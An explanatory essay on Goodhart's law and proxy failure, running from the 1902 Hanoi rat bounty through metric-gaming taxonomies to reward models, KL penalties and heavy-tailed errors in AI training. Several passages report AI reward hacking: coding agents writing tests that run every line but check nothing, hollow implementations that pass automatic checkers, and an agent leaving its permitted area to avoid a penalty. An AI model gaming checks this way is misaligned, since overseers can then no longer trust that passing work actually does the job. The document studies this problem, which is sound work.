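# Metric gaming and degenerate outcomes in optimised systems

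## What proxies, optimisers and degenerate outcomes are

Metric gaming is the pursuit of a high score on a measure at the expense of what its makers wanted it to track. It occurs in schools, hospitals, central banks and companies. Something very similar happens unintentionally in training algorithms and in animals choosing mates. Researchers in several fields have described the problem, mostly under different names. The best known is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once it becomes a target.

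### The Hanoi rat bounty

In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi wanted to reduce the number of rats because bubonic plague was spreading from southern China and researchers had recently shown that rat fleas carry it. Brown rats had colonised the city's new sewers, and some climbed out through the toilets of French villas. The government first sent paid Vietnamese exterminators into the sewers. Michael Vann, the historian who found the kill records in a French archive, told the radio programme Freakonomics in 2012 that the daily count rose from hundreds to a peak of 20,114 on 12 June, with no sign that the rats were running out. Officials then offered everyone in the city one cent per rat. They asked only for the tail because, according to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, they did not want to handle thousands of corpses.

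Catchers handed in large numbers of tails, but then people began to notice live rats without tails. The catchers had realised that a rat released without its tail could still breed, and that each of its young would be worth another cent. Vann told Franceschini (2020), in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that after three months officials discovered that residents were farming rats and smugglers were bringing in rats and other rodents from all over Tonkin, the region around the city. The government turned to quarantining the sick, burning their belongings and often their homes, and seizing corpses. These measures seem to have done more against the plague, but the population hated them.

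Accounts differ on how the bounty ended. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, write that the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged. Vann mentions no such release in either interview. In the Freakonomics programme, the release story is about a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi, for which there is much less evidence. Vann did tell Saigoneer that officials were furious to find their spending had increased the number of rats. But nobody had counted the living rats, and Vann says even the daily count of dead ones was a best guess. It is safest to conclude that the city paid for a great many tails and still had rats.

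The Hanoi case illustrates most of the terms needed for the other cases. The *goal* is what the designer, user or organism needs, here fewer rats (or, ultimately, less plague). The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, here the number of tails. An *optimiser* is any process that raises a quantity. In Hanoi it was the bounty, acting through everyone who responded to it. In other cases it may be a training algorithm, a manager's bonus scheme or competition between firms. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the process favours higher scores. A bounty of ten cents a tail would have exerted more pressure than one cent, and an employer who hires the top scorer among a thousand applicants exerts more than one who hires the top scorer among three.

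John and colleagues use *proxy failure* for cases where optimising a proxy makes it diverge from the goal. They chose the term by analogy with "market failure", and both terms cover partial failures. If a school's test scores rise steeply while its pupils' knowledge rises a little, the proxy has partly failed, even though the pupils are better off than before.

### Two ways for a result to be degenerate

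A *degenerate outcome* scores well but is still bad, and it can arise in two different ways. Hanoi illustrates the more familiar one, a high score with a poor result. Each farmed tail was wrongly counted as a dead city rat, so an official who knew where the tail came from could have found the error in that individual item.

The other way is a collapse to a few repeated forms. Suppose a program suggests baby names, and raters score each suggestion out of ten. One name earns 9.1 and several hundred others earn 9.0. The program's average score weights each name's score by the probability of suggesting that name, so the program can reach the maximum of 9.1 only by suggesting the top name every time, to every parent. If all the names tied at 9.0, every mixture of them would have the same average, and the score would not counteract any loss of variety that happened during training.

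Every rating in this example is correct, but each applies to a single suggestion and so does not measure variety. The fault shows only when someone looks at many suggestions together, so checking individual outputs, however carefully, cannot rule out a collapse. In a generative model (a model that produces text, images or other content), this is usually called *mode collapse*, the concentration of output on a few of the many acceptable answers. A calculator that always gives the same answer to the same sum has not collapsed in this sense, because only one answer is acceptable.

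### Where Goodhart's law comes from

In the 1970s, central banks tried to steer their economies by setting targets for the growth of the money stock, relying on statistical relationships that had held in past data. In a recollection that the blog post *goodharts law* (2018) reprints, the British economist Charles Goodhart says that the oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74 would have weakened some of those relationships anyway. But he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the quantities the authorities had chosen as targets.

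Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when the authorities lean on it to control the economy. He meant it as a humorous throwaway line, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that such regularities may be real and yet depend on the institutions of the period that produced the data. Once a central bank starts to control one of the quantities, banks and traders have reason to do business differently, and the old relationship can no longer be relied on.

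The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion about social statistics. In a version usually dated to 1979, he argued that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. His example was the school achievement test, which is a useful indicator when teachers aim at general competence but a poor one when the scores become the purpose of teaching. Campbell went further than Goodhart, because he held that the teaching deteriorates along with the measurement.

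The sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in her 1997 article on audit in British universities, which McIntyre (2000) lists beside an earlier article by Hoskin on the history of accountability. Strathern's version drops Goodhart's "tend to" and is false as a universal statement, because many targets remain fairly good measures.

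### Why proxies are hard to avoid

John and colleagues give three reasons why it is usually impossible to reward people for achieving the goal itself, which in Hanoi was to reduce the number of rats.

One reason to use a proxy is legibility, meaning what an administrator can observe. A continuous census of rats was not feasible. Even with one, the city could not have used it to pay individuals, because a fall in the total benefits everyone, including people who caught nothing, and does not show who earned the money. Tails were a workable basis for payment because both the catcher and the clerk could count them.

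A measure that captured the goal perfectly would also have to account for every way people might respond and everything that would follow from each response. That might be possible in a simple system, but in a city it would require a complete model of the future. Without one, any measure can fail in circumstances its designer did not foresee.

Finally, a system that must consistently pick the better of any two options has to rank them, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Such a ranking can usually be written as a single number for each option, whether or not anyone computes the number. A committee that weighs ten considerations and then ranks the applicants has compressed the ten into one. This argument is weaker than the other two because it holds only to the degree that consistency is worth having, and John and colleagues accept that some goals, especially social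 ones, do not reduce to a single scale. But it does explain why adding indicators seldom removes the problem, since somebody still has to combine them, and the combination is a new proxy.

### When pressure towards failure arises

Using a proxy does not by itself do harm. If the French had counted rat tails only out of curiosity, the count would not have led to rat farms. According to John and colleagues, pressure towards failure arises when two conditions are both met. The proxy must have consequences, so that people gain or lose by it or some process keeps the high scorers and discards the rest. The system must also be complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that are partly independent of the goal.

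The options open to a Hanoi resident illustrate the second condition. Blocking the pipes by which rats entered a house would have served the goal but produced no tails. Killing a city rat and handing in its tail did both. Farming rats outside the city produced tails but did nothing for the goal, and harmed it if any rats escaped. The bounty was meant to encourage people to kill city rats, but it paid the same for farmed ones, and farming was easier than crawling through a sewer, so people shifted their effort to farming. John and colleagues suspect that this is common, and that the more complex a system is, the more likely it is to contain an easy way to raise the proxy without serving the goal, but they say nobody has yet tested this hypothesis rigorously.

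An optimiser can exploit a proxy without being dishonest or even aware of doing so. A process that tries random variations and keeps whatever scores best will eventually find an easy way to raise the score without serving the goal. Deliberate gaming is only one of four mechanisms by which a proxy and its goal can diverge.

Pressure on a proxy also does not always make it fail. If schools award higher grades every year but the better pupils still receive the better ones, grades have inflated, but an employer can still use them to see who did well. A proxy may be so closely tied to the goal that there is no easy way to improve one without the other. Or the two may diverge so badly that the scheme collapses, which is roughly what happened to the bounty.

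### Training a language model on a score

Building an AI assistant involves the same parts. A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It writes an answer by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict an enormous body of existing text, which makes it fluent. But they want its answers to be useful and true, and nobody has a formula for that.

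Developers ask human raters to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. They use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a score, r. In the standard form, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, a one-point lead for A means about 73%, and a three-point lead means about 95%.

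The language model then writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. This cycle repeats many times, and people never read most of the answers. The reward model's score is a proxy for the rater's choice, which is itself a proxy for what the user needs. Training can exploit an error in either proxy.

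Developers usually measure how far training has moved a model by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the trained model and the starting model. For each possible answer y, let p(y) be the probability that the trained model gives it and q(y) the probability that the starting model gave it. The divergence is the sum, over all answers, of p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y)). It is zero if training has changed nothing. Suppose the starting model gave each of two answers a 50% chance. If the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If it always gives the same answer, the divergence is about 0.69.

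KL divergence measures how much the model has changed from its starting point, but not whether the change was for the better. It is useful because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, often close to what the starting model would write, and its scores are less reliable far outside that range. A common practice is to train on the reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence, so that a change is favoured only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

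### Three kinds of optimiser, and what a designer has to decide

The Hanoi bounty and the reward model are both *fixed formulas*. Someone sets the scoring rule in advance, and it stays the same until someone revises it, whatever people or programs learn to do in the meantime. *Selection* works without a written score, because variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common. In a *market*, buyers judge by spending their own money, and firms that cannot cover their costs go out of business.

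Selection and markets both involve proxies. A peahen that chooses a mate by his plumage is using a visible signal in place of the quality of her future offspring, and John and colleagues treat profit as the market's proxy for prosperity and wellbeing. They argue, however, that the divergence between proxy and goal stays limited where some further pressure acts on whoever uses the proxy. A peahen that relies on a worthless signal leaves fewer descendants to repeat the mistake, whereas a colonial administration could keep paying for rat tails as long as it had the money. If they are right, a system's robustness depends more on the consequences for those who rely on a bad measure than on how cleverly the measure is designed.

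Anyone setting up such a system has to choose an observable measure to stand in for the goal and estimate how strongly it can be optimised before it stops tracking that goal. They also have to decide who judges the result, whether that judge gains from a high score, and how to detect when the score and the goal no longer match.

The last of these needs evidence from outside the score. Officials in Hanoi got some when they learned of tailless rats and rat farms, but they had no count of living rats to compare with the number of tails. Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia, did have an estimate of its living wild pigs. In 2007 the base began paying hunters $40 for each pig's tail, and it asked Rob Holtfreter, a doctoral student at Auburn University who was already tracking and trapping the pigs, to monitor the effect. According to Freakonomics, Holtfreter estimated that there were about 1,000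 pigs at the start. A year and a half later, hunters had claimed more than that number, yet his data showed that the population had grown. It was harder to establish why. A drought had just ended, and the base was giving hunters leftover cafeteria food as bait, which fed far more pigs than the hunters shot. A local meat processor had also been getting calls from people who wanted to collect spare tails.

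## Finding how a proxy and its goal can come apart

Officials in Hanoi learned of the rat farms only after they had paid for the tails. They might have foreseen the farms by asking how a person could get a tail, and how each way of getting one would affect the number of rats. Anyone can ask the same kind of questions about a proposed measure before using it to pay people or train a system.

### Listing the routes to a high score

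John and colleagues draw the possible actions as a diagram, with arrows from each action to the goal, the proxy or both. A designer wants to encourage actions that raise both. As in Hanoi, people tend to shift towards actions that raise only the proxy, and they may make time for these by doing less of the work that serves only the goal.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses the example of a software company that wants skilled engineers and screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. An applicant who spends a year repairing a former employer's private code becomes more skilled but makes no open-source contributions. Writing a substantial open-source tool adds to both. Splitting one spelling correction into twenty separate changes raises the number of contributions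 without improving the applicant's skill.

The designer then has to estimate how hard each route is for whoever is scored. For a person, this depends on the time, money and risk of discovery involved. For a training algorithm, it is roughly how long it takes to reach the route through random variation. John and colleagues observe that actions which raise only the proxy often seem to be easier. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, describe a case in which applicants can always get better measurements by moving effort from the work the company wants to something else. No way of combining those measurements will then reward the wanted work, so the company has to measure something different rather than adjust the weights.

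Rewarding a measure that does not cause the goal can still improve the goal. An exam mark does not cause knowledge, but if invigilators make copying harder than studying, most students will study. Miller and colleagues show this in a small model in which one feature causes ability and a second is only a sign of it. A rule that rewards only the sign still improves ability if changing both features together takes people less effort than changing the sign alone. So a designer cannot reject a measure just because it is a symptom of the goal, or accept one without considering how much effort it takes to game.

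Miller and colleagues also prove that designing rules that lead to improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. A list of routes is therefore a set of causal guesses, and some will be wrong. For example, the evidence they cite suggests that rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive, even though it sounds plausible that it would.

No list of tricks for gaming a metric will be complete. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four general mechanisms by which a proxy can diverge from its goal, and a designer can look for these without having thought of the particular trick. The paper builds on Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a blog post that illustrates all four with examples about height and basketball.

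### Regressional failure

Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure selects partly for its errors. In the simplest model, a candidate's score equals the quality being sought, such as ability, plus random error. Even if the errors average zero over all candidates, most of the top scorers will have errors in their favour. If ability and error follow independent bell curves of equal width, a candidate who scores 10 points above average will typically be only 5 points above average in ability.

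Height helps in basketball, but when Garrabrant wrote, the best player was only 6 feet 3 inches tall. A random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not have been as good.

The sign of regressional failure is that higher scorers are still better on average, but by less than their scores suggest. The top scorers move back towards the average on a second test with independent errors. If nothing else is wrong, the highest scorer is still the best choice, and the designer only needs to expect less of them. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this the most benign of the four mechanisms and the hardest to avoid, because it occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are not identical. How fast the shortfall grows under harder selection depends on how common very large errors are.

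### Extremal failure

A relationship that holds over the ordinary range of a proxy may not hold at extreme values. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, would have struggled to play. He was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of a proxy failing outside the familiar range. First, the designer may have fitted too simple a rule. Suppose that m hours of weekly training are worth 10m − m² to a firm, and that the firm has only ever tried up to one hour. Over that range, the value is close to a straight line of about 10 per hour. Extending that line gives a value of 100 for ten hours, but the actual value is zero. Second, the rule may be right for the familiar range while a different process operates beyond it. For example, a wind gauge may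 read too low above the speed it was built for, so a given reading there corresponds to more damage than past records suggest.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a geometric example in which each point's horizontal position is the proxy and its height is the goal. The two are correlated, but no point can lie outside a large circle centred on the average. If someone draws ten points and keeps the one furthest to the right, it will probably be fairly high as well. If they draw an astronomical number, the one they keep will lie close to the rightmost edge of the circle, where the height is only average because the circle's boundary limits it more than the correlation raises it.

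Two signs of extremal failure are proxy values outside the range of the data that justified the measure, and performance on the goal that falls as the proxy rises. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review of research on AI training, describes this pattern. Early in training, answers with a higher reward are also better. Later, the model produces answers unlike those the reward was based on, and superficial features come to dominate the score.

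*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the categories to AI agents that write software. An agent told to maximise test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, may write tests that run every line but check nothing. The paper also classes 2,243 recorded runs as extremal. In these runs, agents produced hollow implementations that satisfied the automatic checker without doing the job.

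### Causal failure

A proxy may correlate with the goal without causing it. Basketball players are taller than average, but playing basketball doesn't make people taller.

Learning leads to good exam answers, which lead to a high grade. A teacher can raise the grade without improving learning by dictating the answers, which intervenes in the middle of this chain, or by altering the grades, which intervenes at the end. Manheim and Garrabrant add a subtler case, in which someone acts on a shared cause. If two tests both depend on general test-taking skill and a teacher drills that skill, marks may rise on both, but each mark will probably predict the other less well. The pupils are not necessarily worse off, though further drilling may achieve less.

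*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* puts unit tests (small checks on parts of a program) in this category too. Programmers who write many tests tend to have correct code because both come from careful work. But a language model can write passing tests without working carefully. This example overlaps with the one about coverage, so the same superficial test can illustrate both mechanisms.

A designer can recognise causal failure by comparing cases that reached a high score on their own with cases that somebody pushed to the same score. If uncoached pupils with a mark of 80 know more than coached pupils with the same mark, the coaching has raised marks in some way that bypasses knowledge. *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes this mechanism from the other three by the fact that it doesn't occur when one only selects from existing high scorers.

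A proxy can diverge from its goal even when the model is perfectly correct. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses accurate wind measurements to place windmills. If the planner builds enough windmills in one area, they slow the wind.

### Adversarial failure

Other people who know about a measure may manipulate it to serve their own goals. For example, aspiring professional basketball players can lie about their height.

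A proxy can diverge from its goal even without a reward scheme. Suppose a foundation scores grant proposals, and each score is the sum of the proposal's merit and its polish. A consultancy wants the foundation to fund projects that will hire the consultancy, so it polishes only those proposals. Polish, which is the error in the score, now tracks the consultancy's interest. When the foundation picks the top scores, it therefore ends up choosing projects that suit the consultancy.

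In the other version, the designer creates the motive. Manheim and Garrabrant write the person's new goal as the old goal plus the designer's metric. The person then looks for a way to raise the metric through something the designer had treated as constant or never considered. They call the results cobra effects, after the Delhi story, which they describe as "supposed". Before the bounty, nobody in Hanoi had a reason to farm rats, so past experience could not show how many tails a farm could supply.

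A designer can test for gaming by checking whether the relationship between proxy and goal changes when people learn of the measure or when its stakes rise. This requires scores from before the measure was announced, or from a group that does not know about it. Selecting only extreme scores makes gaming easier, because a person who wants to mislead the selector has to manipulate only a few cases.

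### Objections to the categories

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, argues that Goodhart's law is not about regressional failure. If taller players are better on average across the whole range of heights, height is as mediocre a measure after people start using it as it was before, so the relationship has not collapsed. The reply proposes reserving the term "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation already implies.

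This seems right about Goodhart, who was describing relationships that broke down when central banks tried to use them. The category is still useful in practice, because someone who does not know how large a shortfall to expect from noise alone may blame an ordinary shortfall on cheating or dismiss real cheating as noise.

The reply's other complaint is that "adversarial" covers too many different things. It suggests separating rules whose highest score is the wrong outcome from rules that aim at the right outcome but create bad incentives on the way. One example of the second kind is a tax of 10% on incomes up to 50,000 and 15% on the whole of any larger income, because a person whose income rises from 50,000 to 50,001 takes home about 2,500 less. Another comes from training an AI agent to cross a room. The trial ended without a penalty if the agent left the permitted area, so it learned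 to leave at once instead of risking a negative score. The reply also asks whether false reporting deserves its own category. For example, Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, paid executives bonuses for reporting higher earnings, which encouraged them to inflate the accounts.

Manheim replied in the comments that the paper already describes adversarial failure as the least clear of the four. He now thinks that every multi-party failure is one of the single-party mechanisms, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. John and colleagues also treat adversarial failure as a special case of causal failure, and extremal failure as a more general form of regressional failure. They add that regressional and extremal failures begin as mistaken inferences but change the world once somebody acts on them.

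The categories overlap, so arguing over which one a case belongs in is seldom worthwhile. Someone checking a measure can treat noise, extreme values and missing causes as ways its relationship to the goal can fail. The adversarial category adds the question of who would gain from making it fail.

### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

A measure usually ignores some things that matter. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked what happens to those things if an optimiser keeps raising the measure. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes. People want more of every attribute, but each one uses up limited resources. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The proxy counts only some of the attributes, and the optimiser continues until the proxy can rise no further.

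Suppose the goal is √a + √b and the proxy is √a, where a and b are non-negative and sum to at most 10. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of a or b adds less than the one before.

| Stage | a | b | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| Spare resources all go to a | 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| Two units move from b to a | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| The rest of b moves to a | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

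At first the proxy and the goal rise together, because the optimiser is drawing on unused resources. Once these run out, it can raise a only by taking from b, so the proxy keeps rising while the goal falls, eventually to below its starting value. The goal stays above that value until b has fallen to about 0.1, so comparing the goal only with where it started gives almost no warning. Comparing it with its best value so far would show the decline much sooner.

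The first theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalises part of this. If the process settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level there. If one were higher, the optimiser could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts, and score higher. This holds for any optimiser that reaches the maximum, however simple or sophisticated.

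Under their second theorem, the goal can end below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, pushing any attribute indefinitely in either direction must eventually require more resources than are available or make the state worse than the chosen level. Mathematicians call the set of states within both limits *compact*. The second condition is typically met when returns diminish steadily and both resource use and benefits add up across attributes. In the table, b cannot go below zero, which limits the damage. The damage can be greater at a firm that neglects maintenance and can also borrow against its buildings.

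Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content recommendation service whose goal consists of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community wellbeing. They tried every pair of these attributes as the proxy. Each time, the total value rose at first and eventually fell below its starting level.

The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) recorded doubts about how well the paper's results apply to real settings. The model assumes that total resources do not grow and that any mix of attributes within those resources is available. If nobody could raise a without also raising b, the optimiser could not sacrifice b. This is why the list of routes should come first. Under the theorem, a designer has reason to worry about an omitted attribute when some route to a higher score sacrifices it.

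In 1991, the economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026) adapt this result to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They suppose that an AI system divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, and that its evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the uncovered dimensions tend to receive less effort than they would under the best possible allocation, and never more.

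They also propose an index for each dimension: its actual weight in the system's behaviour divided by the weight it should have. Suppose the evaluation accounts for 60% of the system's behaviour and the designers' real values for the other 40%. A dimension that the evaluation ignores then has an index of 0.4, and one that it counts at twice the proper weight has an index of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.6. Developers can calculate the index before release because they can inspect the reward model, which an employer cannot do with an employee. But they must first estimate the proper weights, and if they knew those well, they would have little need for a proxy.

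### When maximising a proxy does harm

Wang and Huang compare the result with the best possible allocation, but a system can fall short of that and still be much better than no system. In the philosophical paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth takes up this distinction and asks when maximising a proxy leads to a bad outcome.

Neth thinks the compactness condition is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the example in the table had begun at a = b = 2, fully optimising the same proxy would have raised the goal from 2.83 to 3.16. Neth also thinks the condition is too strong, because it excludes any goal with a worst possible value. The goal in the table can never fall below zero, yet maximising the proxy from a = b = 3 still did harm.

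Neth replaces it with two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best attainable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. In the example, the best state is a = b = 5, where the goal's value is 4.47, so the condition holds and maximising √a must miss the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then gives a worse result than doing nothing. Starting at a = b = 3 meets this condition, but starting at a = b = 2 does not.

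The size of each loss also matters. Maximising the proxy gives 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31 less than the best state. If finding and pursuing the real goal would lose more than that, fully maximising the proxy is still the better choice. Compared with the status quo, maximising the proxy loses 0.30 from the first starting point and gains 0.33 from the second.

Proxies are therefore not bad in general, and Neth does not quite claim that they are, despite the paper's title. The paper allows that proxies may be acceptable for someone who does not optimise too hard. Neth does consider Actual Balance plausible in most cases, because Neth thinks the world is already somewhat well-rounded. This is convincing for a university department that counts publications, since a department that published a lot of insignificant work would be worse than most existing ones. It is less convincing for a relief agency that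 counts calories delivered during a famine. A monotonous diet is much better than starvation, so maximising calories would help at first, even if the food had no variety. Once people had enough to eat, continuing to maximise calories could do harm.

A designer can apply Actual Balance by asking whether anyone would exchange the present situation for one with the highest attainable score and the most important omitted feature at its worst possible level. If nobody would, someone has to stop or change the optimisation before it finishes. The designer cannot learn from this question when to intervene, because Neth's results concern where the process ends, not how quickly it gets there. The model also leaves out uncertainty and strategic behaviour.

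*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless its designers have conveyed an astronomical amount of information about what they want. But even with very little information, there is some proxy that improves on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

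## Deciding how hard to push a proxy

Anyone who uses a proxy must also decide how hard to optimise it. An employer decides how many applicants to compare, a developer how long to train a model, and a manager how large a bonus to pay. Extra pressure sometimes keeps helping, though less and less, and sometimes helps up to a point and then does harm. Which of these happens depends largely on how often the proxy is very wrong and whether those errors favour bad options.

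### Picking the best of n candidates

Suppose an employer gives each applicant a score equal to their ability plus an error. As in the earlier example of regressional failure, ability and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Here, both have mean 0 and variance 1. On average, half of any score is then due to ability. This is also true of the chosen applicant's score, because the employer chose by score alone.

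The highest of n independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 averages about 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.85 for n = 10,000. The scores here have variance 2, so the winner's expected score is √2 times these figures, and the winner's expected ability is half that score.

| Applicants | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected ability | Expected ability of the ablest applicant |
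|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Comparing ten applicants instead of taking one at random gains 1.09. Another 90 applicants add about 0.7, and a further 9,900 add only 0.95. The total gain grows more slowly as the pool expands but never falls, so the only reason to stop is the cost of assessing more people.

If the two variances differ, the real share of the score is the variance of ability divided by the sum of both variances. The expected gain is the correlation between score and ability, times the average maximum of n draws, times the standard deviation of ability. In the example, the correlation is 0.71. With 100 applicants, a test with a correlation of 0.9 would raise the expected gain to 2.26. The employer would have to assess about 850 applicants to get the same gain from the old test.

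### When very large errors are common

The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Under a normal distribution with variance 1, the chance of an error above 10 is about one in 10²³. Under a power law in which the chance of an error above x is x^−2.5 (for x above 1), it is about one in 300.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the effect of selection under several error distributions. In a simplified version of its model, half the candidates are good (goal = 1) and half are bad (goal = 0). The selector accepts every candidate whose goal plus error exceeds a threshold. The table gives the percentage of accepted candidates who are good.

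| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error (mean 1) | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 85% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 73% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 57% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

To pass, a bad candidate needs an error one point larger than a good candidate does. Under the normal distribution, that extra point becomes less and less likely as the threshold rises. Under the exponential distribution, it always makes passing 2.7 times less likely. Under the power law, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so a very high threshold selects candidates with very large errors and hardly distinguishes good ones from bad. The best threshold in the power-law column is 2, which accepts 59% of all candidates. A threshold of 10 accepts only 0.4% and does much worse.

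El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved similar results for a goal that varies evenly between 0 and 1. The goal rises to a plateau with exponential errors, but with power-law errors it rises and then falls back to the level of a random pick. They call it weak Goodhart when further optimisation is useless and strong Goodhart when it is harmful, meaning worse than stopping earlier. In these examples, the selector does no worse than choosing at random as long as the errors are independent of the goal.

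Selection can do unlimited damage if the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. Suppose a firm hires salespeople based on the sales figures they claim. Honest applicants misremember by a few per cent, while a fraud may claim anything, so a high enough threshold admits only frauds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the expected goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

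They also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure underestimated this drift, but across 100,000 settings of the program it had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's satisfaction. The setting that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, gave a satisfaction of only 986, when the best available was 56,539. The model is very simple and is not evidence about any real platform, but it shows that a high overall correlation does not guarantee that the top-scoring setting is a good one.

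For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. At ρ = 0.9 this means accepting roughly the top half, and at ρ = 0.99 the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995. This rule is only approximate. If the goal also has a heavy tail, the proxy fails only under much stronger selection, and if the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy is an excellent guide among the highest scorers. An investor choosing among start-ups can tolerate large errors if a few of the firms are worth a thousand times as much as the rest.

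Whether strict selection is safe depends on which options the large errors favour, as well as on how heavy the tail of the errors is. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps raising the goal even if the two are correlated. But the paper also gives an example in which large errors occur mainly when the goal is close to zero, and in that case the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², the expected goal of those who score above a high threshold m falls roughly as 1/m². If it falls as 1/x³, the expected goal falls roughly as 1/m³.

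In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply these results to general-purpose AI. They argue that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for such systems, because a measure of human preferences leaves many things out and the error can grow along any of them. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can work out the tail of the error or find the breaking point in advance. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, for example by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin.

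The argument for a margin is sound, but it does not show that the harmful case is the usual one, since an unknown tail could also be light. A developer cannot calculate beforehand when further optimisation will stop helping, but people can often judge samples as optimisation goes on and notice when the results stop improving.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers often limit optimisation with a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this can fail completely if the errors give the reward a heavy tail. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, and be no more useful than the starting model.

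If the starting model's rewards follow the power law above, about one in 10¹⁵ of its answers has a reward over one million. If training makes such answers occur once in 100,000, the average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0002. Few penalties on the divergence would be large enough to prevent that. Users would see no benefit, because the other 99,999 in every 100,000 answers are the same as before. If the rewards were normal with variance 1, raising their average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

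Kwa and colleagues obtain the opposite result when the goal and the error are independent, both have light tails, and the goal has no upper limit. In that case, the expected value of the goal under the best model rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. So in their theory, the type of error matters more than the presence of a penalty.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and 16,000 texts from a chat model with the larger one. Most of the rewards looked roughly normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the highest-scoring of these 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by less than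 0.03, at a divergence of over 13.

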